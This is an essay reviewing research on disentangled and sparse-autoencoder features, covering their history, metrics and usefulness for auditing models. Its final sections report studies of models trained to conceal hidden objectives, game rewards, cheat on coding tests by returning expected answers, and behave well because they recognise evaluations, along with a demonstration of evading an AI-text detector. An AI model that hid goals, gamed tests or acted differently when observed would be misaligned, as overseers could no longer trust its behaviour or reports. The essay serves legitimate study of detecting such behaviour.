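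Something similar can happen in networks that were not designed to show it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The first came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images together. The researchers trained the second conventionally to reproduce the first one's output. Gradually changing a certain weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opened the skull's mouth. Changing weights in the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture incoherently.

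*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for an observer and still behave differently under intervention. The skull is only an illustration, since each network draws one picture and changing a weight isn't the same as changing an activation. But it does show that identical outputs can come from very different internal organisation.

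### Independent of what?

People who say that separated features have value independent of performance could mean any of three things:

- (a) The features can be valuable without improving the model's own accuracy.
- (b) They can be valuable without improving results on standard downstream benchmarks.
- (c) They can be valuable without improving any measurable outcome.

SAEs leave the model unchanged no matter how good their features are, so it is easy to accept that these features don't improve the model's own accuracy.

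Interpretability can also vary independently of downstream benchmark scores, as codes A and B show, but only to a degree. Features that tie with an ordinary probe may still be much easier to read. If they do clearly worse, that is more worrying, because it may reveal a defect that would also affect a human reader. For example, the "living room" feature that missed the French phrase would also have misled anyone who trusted its label. Smith and colleagues' SAEs lost information about harmful requests on unfamiliar prompts, and someone who inspects only the SAEs' features can't recover that information.

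The claim that separated features have value apart from any measurable outcome is much harder to defend, because inspecting a model is itself a task. To test whether the features help people find flaws in models, researchers can give them to one group, withhold them from another, and count the flaws each group finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests, which they call *application-grounded*. Real users do a real task, and researchers measure whether explanations help them find more errors, discover new facts or reduce discrimination. The comparison should include explanations written by people.

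Such experiments take a lot of resources, so Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe less demanding methods. Researchers can give ordinary people a simplified task, or skip human subjects and measure a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity. They consider a proxy most appropriate once human experiments have validated it. Disentanglement scores and the sparsity of an SAE are such proxies, so a better result on either is only indirect evidence that people can understand the features.

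The objection that inspection is a task therefore shows that (c) is not a reason to avoid testing. An experiment could refute the claim that separated features help with auditing. But the objection does not refute (a) or (b). Features might help auditors find twice as many flaws without making the model more accurate or improving a probe on any standard benchmark.

Sometimes separated features may improve ordinary performance in a way that nobody has measured yet. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied networks that perform equally well at first but respond differently to further training. Their simplest task was to learn the function $y = |x|$, which is symmetric around zero. A network trained in the usual way tends not to represent this symmetry in one place, but they also built networks by hand in which changing a single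 weight changes the slope on both sides.

They then trained each network only on positive values of $x$, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, and repeated this cycle many times. The networks received no examples with negative $x$, so errors there measured how much of the original function they had forgotten. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less. Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage for Picbreeder networks and showed that training new networks to copy the better-organised representations also reduced forgetting.

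These networks are tiny, and the benefit depends on the new training being compatible with the network's structure. If the new slope was too far from the old one, training could break the symmetry even in a hand-built network. "Unified factored" representations are also more strictly defined than disentangled ones, because they must encode each regularity only once as well as keep independent factors apart. The experiments therefore don't show that separation alone reduces forgetting. Still, later training made obvious a difference that was not visible in the initial error, so when separated features improve no score, the reason may sometimes be only that nobody has measured the right thing.

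### Understanding as an end in itself

Some people would want to understand neural networks even if it had no practical use. Olah describes them as full of beautiful structure that would make the research worthwhile even if safety concerns were less pressing. This argument holds even if understanding a model doesn't reveal flaws or make it easier to edit.

*Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) considers whether interpretability is valuable in itself. It might be, because many people regard understanding as one of the ultimate goals of science, and interpretability is closely tied to understanding. Beisbart and Räz don't think this is enough, because scientists try to understand only phenomena they consider worth studying. A defender therefore also has to argue that trained networks are worth studying, which is easier for a large language model than for a network that sorts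 apples.

One could argue instead that scientists need interpretable models to understand other things, such as tumours. Beisbart and Räz discuss a reply from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who studied a neural network that identifies melanoma. Sullivan thinks scientists' understanding is limited by uncertainty about how the model relates to the disease, not by ignorance of how the model works inside. If that is right, an opaque model can still improve our understanding of melanoma.

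Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people often ask for interpretability because they want something else, such as a justification for a decision or protection from discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get it. For example, a bank might detect discrimination by comparing its decisions for similar applicants, without examining the model's internals. Krishnan argues that focusing on interpretability therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) agrees that people typically seek interpretability as a means to other goals, including safety, user trust and public accountability.

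Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan is too quick to conclude that interpretability has no intrinsic value. Even if it has none, they say, it could resemble money, which people reasonably want before they know exactly what they will spend it on. Potts argues similarly for scientific theory. Epidemiologists benefit from genetics, and structural engineers from models of wind shear, so Potts thinks AI engineers should expect to benefit from a theory of how networks work.

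The comparison with money is less convincing for a particular set of features than for understanding in general. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. A rough description may be enough for a crude intervention but not for a guarantee about the model's performance, and a curious scientist might want something else. Features that serve one purpose well could be of little use for another.

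A list of features may also explain less than it seems to. For instance, knowing that a network has a feature for Arabic script doesn't explain how it recognises Arabic. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that such a feature might respond only to the letters of the alphabet, or might also be sensitive to grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

Longer lists of features can even hide a model's structure. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. An SAE with too many features might learn nine, one for each combination, which would hide the simpler structure. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue more broadly that explaining a system's parts separately fails to show how the system works as a whole, which they think we must understand to make it safe.

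People who value understanding for its own sake can still test whether they have it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe experiments in which people are given an explanation and an input, and have to predict the model's output or say what would change it. If separated features don't improve these predictions, they probably haven't given anyone much understanding of the model. Even if they do help, people can reasonably disagree about how much that understanding is worth when nobody has a further use for it.

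## Did the original research programme conflate usefulness with interpretability?

The original research programme mostly didn't conflate the two. The researchers who first made the case for disentanglement wanted better predictors, and they didn't argue that it would help people understand models. A few years later, researchers began to promise interpretability as well, and some treated evidence for one benefit as evidence for the other. But it was also reasonable to expect both benefits from the same representation.

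### The original case

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) set out the goal that disentanglement research adopted, which was to learn representations that make it easier to extract useful information "when building classifiers or other predictors". Its reasons for disentangling factors all concern how well a machine would learn.

One reason to disentangle factors is that researchers often don't know which task a representation will serve. A common alternative is to build *invariant* features, which ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, but the discarded information may matter for the next task. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the most robust approach is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) illustrates this with photographs of faces.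 A program that recognises expressions doesn't need the person's identity, even though identity may affect the pixels more than expression does. A representation that separates the two would suit both face recognition and expression recognition.

Bengio and colleagues also expected disentangling to help with *transfer*, the use of knowledge from one task in another. If each task depends on a few factors and the tasks share some of them, what a learner discovers about a shared factor in one task should help with the others. As evidence, they pointed to two transfer competitions in 2011, both won by methods that learn representations. These wins support learned representations in general, but they are little evidence for disentangling, because nobody had shown that the winners' features were disentangled.

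The remaining reason was robustness. The pixels of a photograph depend on the lighting and on the shapes and materials of objects, and a shadow can look like an object's edge. A representation that separated objects from their shadows should be less affected by such variation.

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) contains the strongest version of the claim, describing disentangling as "almost like pre-solving any possible task" relevant to the data. A learner facing a new task would only have to find the few parts of the representation that mattered for that task.

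The argument is not about people understanding a model. When Bengio and colleagues wrote about understanding, they meant the AI's understanding of the world. They came closest to interpretability when they remarked that the variables in probabilistic models have clear meanings. They valued this because it lets researchers work separately on designing a model, training it and drawing inferences from it. They mentioned people mainly because they wanted to reduce the large amount of effort engineers spent designing features by hand.

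Their proposed method for evaluating features fits this reading. They described training a classifier on the learned features, using one that takes little compute to train, such as a linear classifier. They worried that this evaluation might be incomplete, but only because the features might perform differently on other tasks.

### Why one representation might do both

One passage does connect the structure of data to human concepts. Bengio and colleagues assumed that examples of different categories form separate clusters. For example, if you gradually blend a picture of a cat into a picture of a car, most of the images in between don't look like anything real. They noted that this fits the idea that people named categories because their brains discovered such clusters, and that machine learning tasks often involve predicting those categories.

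This suggests what could be called the *shared-factors hypothesis*, which says that the factors that generate the data are also the ones that people have words for and that tasks depend on. If it is true, a representation that isolates these factors should be both interpretable and useful. Bengio and colleagues concluded only that such a representation would be useful.

Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, thought that representations are often better if people can interpret them, "regardless of whether humans will use them directly or not". For instance, predicting gender from photographs of faces should be much easier if the representation directly records facial hair and makeup. On this view, interpretable features should also improve predictions.

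Ridgeway's own examples also show a problem with the hypothesis. The survey covers *factorial* representations, whose coordinates are statistically independent, an idea Ridgeway connects to Horace Barlow's earlier work on biological and artificial coding. But the factors that people name are often not independent. A representation that treated facial hair and gender as independent would generate bearded women as often as bearded men.

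The best way to divide the factors can also depend on the task. Someone generating typical pictures of a person may want to treat their usual glasses as part of their identity. A high-security face recognition system should separate glasses from identity, or it might admit an impostor wearing the same pair. Both divisions are easy to describe in words, so readability alone doesn't determine which one is useful.

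Ridgeway says that an interpretable representation has to be unique, because it is hard to attach meaning to coordinates that you could exchange for equally valid ones. Uniqueness matters much less for prediction, since a linear classifier does equally well with the separated and the mixed apple codes from the previous section. So even if the shared-factors hypothesis is true, it is a stronger reason to think that separated features help readers than that they help predictors.

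### The β-VAE and its score

By 2016, interpretability had become a selling point. The full title of InfoGAN, a method published that year, includes the phrase "interpretable representation learning". Higgins and colleagues describe InfoGAN as training an image generator together with a second network, and maximising the information that the second network's output carries about some of the generator's random inputs. Those inputs can then come to control recognisable properties of the image, such as a person's hairstyle.

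Higgins and colleagues also promised "interpretable factorised" representations when they introduced the β-VAE, and called them an important precursor to AI that learns and reasons as humans do. The specific benefits they listed were faster learning through reuse across tasks, reasoning about new combinations of familiar factors, and detecting novelty. These mostly help the machine, much like the benefits in the original case.

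Higgins and colleagues also compared methods by inspecting the representations, changing one coordinate at a time and looking at how the picture changed. In an ordinary VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, the coordinate that turned the head also changed the person's emotion and gender, and whether they wore glasses. The β-VAE separated the direction of the head from these properties. This is direct, if informal, evidence that the β-VAE's coordinates were easier to interpret.

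They also wanted a number that would let them compare models, and this is where the two aims merged. Their score requires a simulator that generates images from known factors. It works as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate $L$ pairs of images. The two images in each pair have the same size, but their other factors vary at random.
3. Encode the images. For each pair, take the absolute difference between the two codes, coordinate by coordinate, and average these differences over all the pairs:

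$$z_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|z_{1,l} - z_{2,l}\right|.$$

4. Repeat this many times, and train a linear classifier to tell from $z_{\text{diff}}$ which factor was the same within the pairs. Its accuracy is the score.

If one coordinate follows size and nothing else, it will hardly differ between two images that share a size. The classifier can therefore learn that a difference near zero in that coordinate means "size". Higgins and colleagues used a linear classifier so that it couldn't do complicated disentangling itself.

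Higgins and colleagues wrote that separate coordinates would allow robust classification by very simple classifiers, "hence providing interpretability", and that the score measures interpretability because the classifier is simple. But no person reads anything in this procedure. Higgins and colleagues assumed that the simulator's factors were interpretable, which is reasonable when people chose those factors. The score measures whether the code reflects the factors in a way that a simple classifier can use, not whether a person can read it.

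The score is still better than an ordinary test of accuracy, as the apple codes show. Let $d_s$ be the average absolute difference in size between two random apples, and $d_c$ the average difference in colour. With many pairs, $z_{\text{diff}}$ is approximately:

| Same within each pair | Size and colour stored separately | Sum and difference stored |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $(0,\; d_c)$ | $(d_c/\sqrt2,\; d_c/\sqrt2)$ |
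| Colour | $(d_s,\; 0)$ | $(d_s/\sqrt2,\; d_s/\sqrt2)$ |

If size and colour have the same distribution, the separated code scores 100% and the mixed code scores 50%, which is no better than guessing. An ordinary linear probe for size would do equally well with both codes, so it would not reveal this difference.

But suppose that size varies twice as much as colour. Both numbers in the mixed code are then twice as large when colour is the same within each pair. The classifier only has to check whether the numbers are large, and with enough pairs it will score 100%, even though each coordinate mixes size and colour. A code that stores size and leaves out colour would also get a perfect score, because the classifier could output "colour" whenever the size coordinate isn't close to zero. Locatello and colleagues mention that a later metric, FactorVAE, used a different classifier partly to deal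 with a corner case in this score.

Inferring interpretability from the classifier's success was therefore a mistake, but it doesn't show that Higgins and colleagues confused interpretability with performance in general. They warned that the independent coordinates produced by principal component analysis may lack interpretability, and they said that the probability a model assigns to its data is a poor guide to disentanglement. However, they didn't distinguish interpretability from how easily a simple classifier can use the representation.

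*Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* is about separating out the factors that a classifier normally doesn't need, such as the handwriting style of a digit. Finding these factors could be worthwhile even if it didn't improve the classifier.

### A growing list of promises

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues listed several benefits that researchers had attributed to disentangled representations. These representations were supposed to have a compact and interpretable structure, help with downstream tasks and transfer, allow learning from few examples, and remove the influence of irrelevant factors. They were also supposed to help answer questions about what would happen if something in the world changed.

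Locatello and colleagues cited a paper by Bengio and colleagues, among others, for the claim about compact and interpretable structure. That paper recommends separating the factors that explain the data, but it doesn't say that this would help a human reader. Its account of what makes a representation good had become part of a broader claim that included interpretability.

Locatello and colleagues did not find that disentanglement improves sample efficiency, which is evidence against one of its advertised benefits. But their experiments didn't test whether it helps people understand or inspect a model. They asked future researchers to demonstrate the practical benefits of whichever notion of disentanglement they enforce.

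### A new purpose for separated features

Elhage and colleagues saw superposition as an obstacle to making claims about safety. They thought that superposition lets a small network behave somewhat like a much larger one, so removing it would probably make models perform worse.

Bengio and colleagues wanted to separate factors because they expected this to help a model learn, whereas Elhage and colleagues wanted to separate features even if it made the model uncompetitive. They argued that a poor model without superposition would still be useful to researchers as a ground truth for studying superposition in ordinary models.

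Elhage and colleagues also explained how their question differs from the one disentanglement research asks. By default, the coordinates of a VAE's representation have no special status, and a rotated version would serve just as well. Disentanglement research tries to make certain directions special, which they describe as imposing a *privileged basis*. A layer of neurons usually has one already, because the network applies an operation such as a ReLU to each neuron separately. Many neurons do respond to a single feature, so polysemantic neurons are an anomaly that superposition might explain. If generative models also rely on superposition, it might explain why disentanglement has been so difficult.

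The purpose changed much more than the mathematics. *Sparse coding* has nearly the same objective as a sparse autoencoder but searches for the best feature activities separately for each input. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues presented it as a good way to obtain features for classifiers, citing experiments in which it clearly beat other strong methods at recognising objects when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples per class.

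In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied a similar objective to a language model's activations, for a different reason. They began from the complaint that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. A good decomposition into features, they wrote, would allow researchers to do six things:

- work out how much a feature contributes to a layer's output on a particular example;
- monitor the network for the activation of a particular feature;
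- change the network's behaviour predictably by changing its features;
- show that the network has learned a certain property of the data;
- show that it is using that property to produce a particular output;
- design inputs that activate a chosen feature and produce certain outputs.

The list doesn't include higher accuracy, but most of its items are still practical uses, so it would be misleading to say that interpretability had replaced usefulness. The features were now meant for a person studying the model, rather than for a classifier trained on them.

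Performance still had a role in the argument. Bricken and colleagues wanted features with understandable causes and effects, but they also wanted the features to account for a significant part of what the layer does. The language model's loss, measured while the model relies on the features, is used to check how much they leave out. Nobody expects the features to improve the loss.

Without accuracy as a goal, it was hard to tell whether the method was working. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for something as easy to measure as the test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

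### Why DeepMind expected better probes

The lack of a good measure helps explain why the performance argument came back. Smith and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows the true features of a language model, so there is nothing to compare an SAE's features with. They therefore looked for a task they could measure objectively and describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deceptive models, they should make something new possible today.

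They chose the detection of harmful requests because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on unfamiliar data. According to their account, a probe can learn three kinds of pattern:

- noise, which is specific to the training examples;
- spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original data but fail elsewhere;
- true signal, which continues to hold on new kinds of data.

With enough data, probes can easily learn to filter out noise. Their success on unfamiliar data therefore depends on whether they rely more on the true signal than on spurious correlations.

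Smith and colleagues expected interpretability to give an SAE probe "a valuable inductive bias", a helpful tendency to favour some patterns over others that fit the training data equally well. They thought of harmful intent as a fairly simple logical combination of basic concepts that the SAE would represent cleanly. A probe restricted to a few features would then pick out these concepts and have little room for anything else.

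This prediction relies on a version of the shared-factors hypothesis. It assumes that the concepts people can name are the ones that determine whether a request is harmful, and that a good SAE will find them. When ordinary probes did better, Smith and colleagues proposed several explanations that challenge different parts of this reasoning.

The SAEs may be the reason the expected gain did not appear. Their features may not correspond cleanly to the basic concepts, or the dictionary may lack some directions the probe needs. If so, the hypothesis could still be true, and better SAEs might produce the gain.

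Other explanations would apply even to a perfect SAE. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, perhaps because it depends on the subjective judgement of whoever labels the requests, though Smith and colleagues noted that this would make the success of linear probes surprising. The SAE may also represent spurious patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, as it did with the question marks that appeared only in harmless prompts. Separating features makes it easier to see which ones a probe relies on, but the probe can still rely on the wrong ones.

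Smith and colleagues distinguished interpretability from accuracy. They said that an imperfect description of a model could still help people investigate it, and they used the probing task because interpretability is hard to measure directly. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly called for testing interpretability methods on downstream tasks against strong baselines. The weak point is the assumption that a feature useful to a human reader should also be useful to a probe.

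### Confusion, shared hypothesis or different aims?

The β-VAE score is the best example of conflating usefulness with interpretability. Higgins and colleagues inferred interpretability from the success of a linear classifier, and the mixed apple code shows that this inference can fail. Bengio and colleagues didn't conflate the two, since they promised better predictors and judged representations by how well they supported prediction. Elhage and colleagues didn't either, since they expected usefulness and interpretability to conflict.

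The shared-factors hypothesis explains more of the disentanglement literature than conflation does. It may be wrong, but holding it doesn't require confusing usefulness with interpretability. Ridgeway states it explicitly in claiming that interpretable representations make prediction easier, and it is implicit in the way the β-VAE work combines "interpretable" factors with faster learning. It also explains why Smith and colleagues, who knew the two aims were different, still expected readable features to produce better probes.

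Researchers' different aims better explain the change between 2012 and 2022. Bengio and colleagues wanted machines that could learn many tasks, while Elhage and colleagues wanted to find out what existing networks were doing and whether they were safe. Their research shares some mathematics and vocabulary, but the later work didn't depend on the earlier promise of better performance.

If researchers had merely confused two unrelated aims, the weak performance results would not be evidence about interpretability. But if interpretability and usefulness both depend on finding the factors that people name and tasks use, a failure to improve performance is some evidence that the methods haven't found those factors. It is fairly weak evidence, because many predictors can do just as well with the same factors mixed together.

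## Do separated features help people inspect and audit a model?

Separated features help people understand a small representation. They have also helped auditors find problems in large language models. In the broadest comparison so far, however, they added little, and well-designed prompting did much better. They seem to help most when researchers have a way to pick a few interesting features out of thousands, for instance by comparing two versions of the same model.

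### Matching pictures with sliders

Doshi-Velez, who had argued for testing interpretability on people, helped run such a test for disentangled representations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the test. Each participant saw a starting picture and a target picture, with one control (usually a slider) for each coordinate of a model's representation. Moving a control changed its coordinate, and the model immediately redrew the starting picture. Participants had to make the two pictures match closely, and could skip a pair after trying for 30 seconds.

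If one slider changes only size and another only position, a person can set them one after the other, but if every slider changes both, each correction disturbs an earlier one. The task therefore directly tests whether people can use the coordinates.

The researchers used two data sets with five true factors each. One was the hearts, ovals and squares from the β-VAE experiments, and the other was a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. For each data set, 15 online workers tried three models with five coordinates: a generator controlled by the true factors, an ordinary VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which has no penalty that might encourage separation.

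| Data | Model | Disentanglement score | Reconstruction error | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 8.1 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 8.9 | 75% |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 3.3 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 0.0 | 83% |

On the shapes, the plain autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error but was by far the hardest to use. This is good evidence that the model with the best ordinary performance score can be the least readable.

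Another possible explanation is that a model with a higher error can draw fewer different pictures, so people reach the target by luck more often. Ross and colleagues think this may play some part, but it can't explain the curves, where the true factors reconstructed perfectly and people solved the most questions with them.

A few participants also thought aloud. One understood all five sliders for the true factors of the shapes almost at once, but couldn't say what the autoencoder's sliders did. People who didn't understand the sliders tended to move them by trial and error while watching the percentage match. One said this was mindless enough that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

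Nobody knows the true factors behind handwritten digits, so Ross and colleagues compared only learned models. They recruited 105 workers, 15 for each of seven models. Among the models with five sliders, workers solved 38% of questions using a plain autoencoder and 62% using the β-TCVAE, a relative of the β-VAE that penalises statistical dependence between coordinates. They did best, at 73%, with a version trained with human labels to give the digit's identity its own control.

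The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers excluded workers who solved none of the seven questions. That left only 42% of those who tried a ten-coordinate autoencoder, compared with 88% of those who tried the ten-coordinate version of the labelled model.

The results depended heavily on the choice of test. Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional quiz, in which people looked at example pictures and guessed whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. In one version, people scored 81% on the curves with the plain autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. They could answer by matching pictures without understanding anything, and some true factors were unfairly hard. For example, a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks like one that hasn't rotated at all. This quiz alone might have led a researcher to conclude that separation doesn't help people.

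Matching pictures is very different from auditing a model. Participants didn't have to find a flaw, and the models had only five or ten coordinates. Ross and colleagues suspect that people couldn't understand a representation with 100 coordinates unless only a few mattered at a time. An SAE is meant to have only a few features active at a time, but Templeton and colleagues' limit of fewer than 300 on an average token still allows far more than a person can keep in mind.

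### What an auditor can see in a text detector

Teachers, journal editors and employers use software that tries to recognise AI-written text, and a wrong answer can harm someone who wrote their own essay. The most accurate detectors are neural networks that give no reasons. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to build one that does, in four steps:

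1. They trained the small language model Gemma-2-2B to tell human text from AI text.
2. They adapted existing SAEs to this detector's activations at four layers.
3. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature. Using only the description, it then had to predict how active the feature would be on 50 documents. The researchers kept features for which the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was above 0.7.
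4. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining features.

They also skipped the first step and built classifiers on the features of the original Gemma model. The table gives each detector's AUC on texts like those in training and on two unfamiliar collections, the COLING test set and RAID. The SAE rows use only features with good descriptions.

| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING test | RAID |
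|---|---|---|---|
| Trained neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Grammar and style features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| SAE features of the trained detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| SAE features of the original model (adapted SAEs) | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

Making the trained detector readable reduced its accuracy only slightly. The features of the original model did slightly worse on familiar texts but much better on the unfamiliar COLING texts. This looks like the gain in generalization that Smith and colleagues hoped for but didn't find when they tried to detect harmful requests.

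Much of the gain may come from leaving the language model unchanged, though, rather than from the SAEs. Training a whole network on one collection of texts can make it rely on quirks of that collection. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear probe on the original model's activations, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on academic peer reviews, where every trained detector was almost perfect, even the one that used only grammar and style. That suggested the task was too easy, and the list of features showed why. One important feature responds to double colons after bold section headings, and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but 11 by people. Another responds to opening square brackets. The words "potential" and "thorough" also counted towards AI authorship, while starting a sentence with "I" or writing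 that something "seems" true counted towards a human author.

An editor could not have learned this from an accuracy score, even one of 100%. The editor can now decide whether a formatting habit is a fair reason to accuse someone, and remove the feature if it isn't. Dugan and colleagues think the answer isn't obvious, because a habit that AI systems show everywhere may be legitimate evidence.

An auditor also needs to know whether the descriptions match what drives the detector's decisions. To test this, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's stated importance. The rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 on peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 on the more varied COLING texts, where removing a feature moved the output opposite to the expected direction for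 19–40% of features. An auditor could therefore trust the list much more for peer reviews than for general text.

In another test, a language model tried to make AI text pass as human. When simply asked to do this, it changed at most 8.7% of the detector's decisions. When given a list of the active features, updated over three rounds, it changed 60–100% of them. The list therefore captures much of what the detector relies on, but it would also help someone evade the detector.

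Descriptions of features tend to be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", but every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will probably mention only "Tom" and still get a perfect score. In an informal check by Dugan and colleagues, about half of the features had nearly perfect descriptions, and the rest had this problem to varying degrees. The researchers tested the descriptions with language models, so we don't yet know whether a teacher or a student contesting a real decision would make better judgements with them.

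### Finding behaviour that someone has hidden

Auditing a language model is harder because nobody knows what to look for. Researchers study this with *auditing games*, in which one team trains an unwanted behaviour into a model and others try to find it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the goal of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this goal. Three of the four human teams found the goal, using methods that included SAEs. This showed that such an audit was possible, but with only four teams using several tools, the experiment couldn't determine how much each tool contributed. The audit is also hard to repeat with the same people because they already know the answer.

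Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which allowed them to run thousands of audits. They trained copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 made-up documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

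The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every audit, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

For the SAE tool, they ran 50 general questions through the model and recorded the 50 most active features at each token. They discarded tokens whose features had no common theme, since those were probably noise.

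The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits by chatting alone. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The three best tools didn't look inside the model at all:

- *Text completion* gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Agents that used it succeeded 58.0% of the time.
- *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and reached 53.2%.
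- *Prefilling* forces the model to start its answer with chosen words, and reached 51.6%.

In each case, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same three tools did no better than chatting. So the figures partly reflect how much work the researchers put into making each tool easy to use, and an improved SAE tool might do better.

SAEs did help in one case, with a version of a model that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 8 of 16 audits with the SAE, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting. The tool listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and uncovered the bias. But prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model.

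The tool did not help the agent catch a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE found a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but the auditor still doesn't reach the right answer. A more capable agent or a person might have followed up on the clue.

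The set-up also put SAEs at some disadvantage. General questions won't activate features for behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals revealed this. User sampling found it in 15 of 16 audits of one version, because the model wrote user messages that mentioned working there. The SAE was also a public one for the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for anything the model learned later.

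These results are therefore weak evidence about what the best possible SAE could do. They are much better evidence about current practice, where adding a standard SAE to tools that need fewer resources seems to help an auditor very little in most cases.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used SAEs in its pre-release audit of a commercial model and published the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks.

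The audit concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Companies test models with scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of wrongdoing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse in real use.

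Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through its later training, and checked that the SAE also worked on other versions. It then ranked features by how much their average activity increased between an early version and the final one. The feature whose activity increased most on the 100 tempting scenarios responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also became more active on some of the tests.

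The ten features that rose most on the tempting scenarios also included word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons after field names in data files, so people had to decide which features might matter. They had a good idea of what to look for, since the model's output already described the scenarios as possible tests.

To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it by steering, subtracting one direction at a time from the model's activations. Ten directions were SAE features. The other four were *contrastive vectors*, each the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario."

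Every direction made the model mention testing less often, and some made it misbehave. The highest misbehaviour rate was 8–9%, and most directions gave rates between 0 and 5%. Ten randomly chosen SAE features, applied at the same strength as the selected ones, reduced mentions of testing by less and never caused misbehaviour, so the effects are unlikely to come from the strength of the disturbance alone.

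The result showed that a perfect score on the test was partly misleading, which people couldn't have learned from the score alone. But the 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to get visible effects, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. A direction might also combine recognition of tests with something related to ethics, which Anthropic considers unlikely but couldn't rule out. Or steering might have impaired the model's reasoning.

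The effect also depended on the test. Steering raised misbehaviour to a few per cent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but left it at zero on scenarios about financial crime. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less on the original 100 scenarios than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

SAE features did not beat the contrastive vectors at this task, although the comparison is rough because the researchers scaled the two kinds of direction differently. Contrastive vectors are also far easier to make, since each takes only two sentences, whereas an SAE has to be trained on a huge number of activations. But only the SAE provided the ranked list, from which the researchers could have discovered evaluation awareness even if nobody had thought of it.

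In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of the responses that didn't mention a test would be misaligned. Suppressing a feature can therefore change a model's behaviour even when the feature explains very little of how that behaviour normally varies between prompts.

Anthropic also reported that no features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that had changed, but warned that this result doesn't rule out deception. The finding is much weaker than the guarantee Elhage and colleagues hoped to get from a complete list of features.

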